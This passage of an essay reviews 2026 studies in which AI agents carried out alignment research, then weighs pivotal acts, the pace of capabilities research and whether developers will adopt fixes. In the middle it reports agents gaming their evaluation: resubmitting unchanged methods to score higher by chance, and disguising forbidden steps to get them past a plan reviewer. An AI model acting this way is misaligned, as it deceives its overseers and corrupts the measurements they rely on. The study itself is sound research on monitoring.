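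The best results so far come from the first two kinds of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, devised a new one and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

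A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which stopped agents from neglecting a difficult one. A method that closed half the gap on four benchmarks and none on a fifth scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%.

For all ten failures, the leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The methods were still only partial fixes. In one run on sycophancy, agents that could read each other's findings closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for agents that couldn't.

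Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had to submit their ideas without trying them, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result shows that a fast search with feedback can beat a single good guess, but it doesn't show who has better ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

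A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved an agent resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden step to get it past the program that reviewed their plans. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluation.

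They also tried something close to the plan of small steps. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set of only about 2,400 examples brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

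In this study, people chose which failures to address, and the agents didn't design the benchmarks they worked towards. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The study supports Christiano's view of experiments with measurable results, but it doesn't test Wentworth's claim that people won't know what to ask for.

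Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model, Opus 4.8, more open-ended work. The research questions came from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, an agent had six days, GPUs and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the submissions graded the agent's papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

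The agents did all the engineering without help, which surprised most of the researchers surveyed beforehand. They were much worse at deciding what to do. Both agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each left more than half of its model budget unspent. One of the original authors complained that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with it.

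In both runs, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. So these models may be better at judging research than at producing it, as Christiano would expect. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The agents also used the criticism poorly, mostly adding caveats instead of starting again. This is early evidence from only two papers, whose graders knew that an AI had written them, and newer models may do better.

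OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company uses AI in its own research. In September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028 and hopes it could also work on alignment.

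All of these agents were much less restricted than an oracle. They ran code and trained models, and those in Kirgis' study also had full access to the web. People could run the experiments for an oracle instead. If each of the 1,601 methods took someone an hour to set up and record, a team of ten could finish in about four weeks.

Chen and colleagues found that removing internet access made no detectable difference to work on sycophancy, but leaving out the initial literature survey made the results noticeably worse. Each finding comes from a single run. The findings suggest that developers could cut off an AI that does research from the outside world more easily than from knowledge about AI. But Yudkowsky objected to what the AI would have to know and think about, so isolating it wouldn't answer his objection.

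### From a good result to a pivotal act

Faster alignment research isn't enough to end the acute risk period. Somebody could use the results to build a powerful aligned AI to perform one of the other acts, such as destroying the hardware. In that case, the research only prepares for the pivotal act. Otherwise, everyone who could build a dangerous AI would have to adopt the results in time.

AI is also speeding up capabilities research, which creates the danger. Suppose that at today's pace, people would need 20 years to solve alignment but only 5 to build an AI that could destroy the world. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the dangerous system arrives in six months and the solution in two years. For the solution to arrive first, alignment research would have to speed up more than four times as much as capabilities research. Chen and colleagues fear that capabilities research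 will speed up more, because feedback is easier to get for capabilities, and the worst alignment failures may appear only in tasks that last for days.

Developers appear to take this seriously. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In November, *AI #193*, by the blogger thezvi, quoted a document Anthropic filed before its planned sale of shares, in which the company warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

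Companies are more likely to adopt a method if it costs little and doesn't make their products worse. Chen and colleagues' 2,400 examples suggest that some fixes may be inexpensive. But a company must also believe that it needs the fix and apply it correctly. Yudkowsky guesses that the leading developer and five others could destroy the world within about two years. If each has an independent 95% chance of adopting a sound method properly, the chance that all six do so is about 74%. At 90% each, it is about 53%, and it falls further as more developers catch up. Governments might require everyone to use the method, but they would have to agree to this and be able to verify compliance.

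OpenAI's experience in August shows how a partial rule can shift work elsewhere. In the week after the company tightened security for its Astra models, the computing power that researchers used on them for one kind of training fell by 59.2%. Increased use on other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI had chosen the restriction and could see where its own chips were being used, whereas a rule that covered only some companies would leave the others free to use their chips as before.

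Christiano rejects the idea that a single act has to solve the whole problem. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the risk, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. The agents of 2026 fit this picture fairly well, because they can improve alignment in small, measurable ways while people decide what to work on. But many small improvements wouldn't protect people from a developer who ignored those improvements and built a sufficiently powerful AI.
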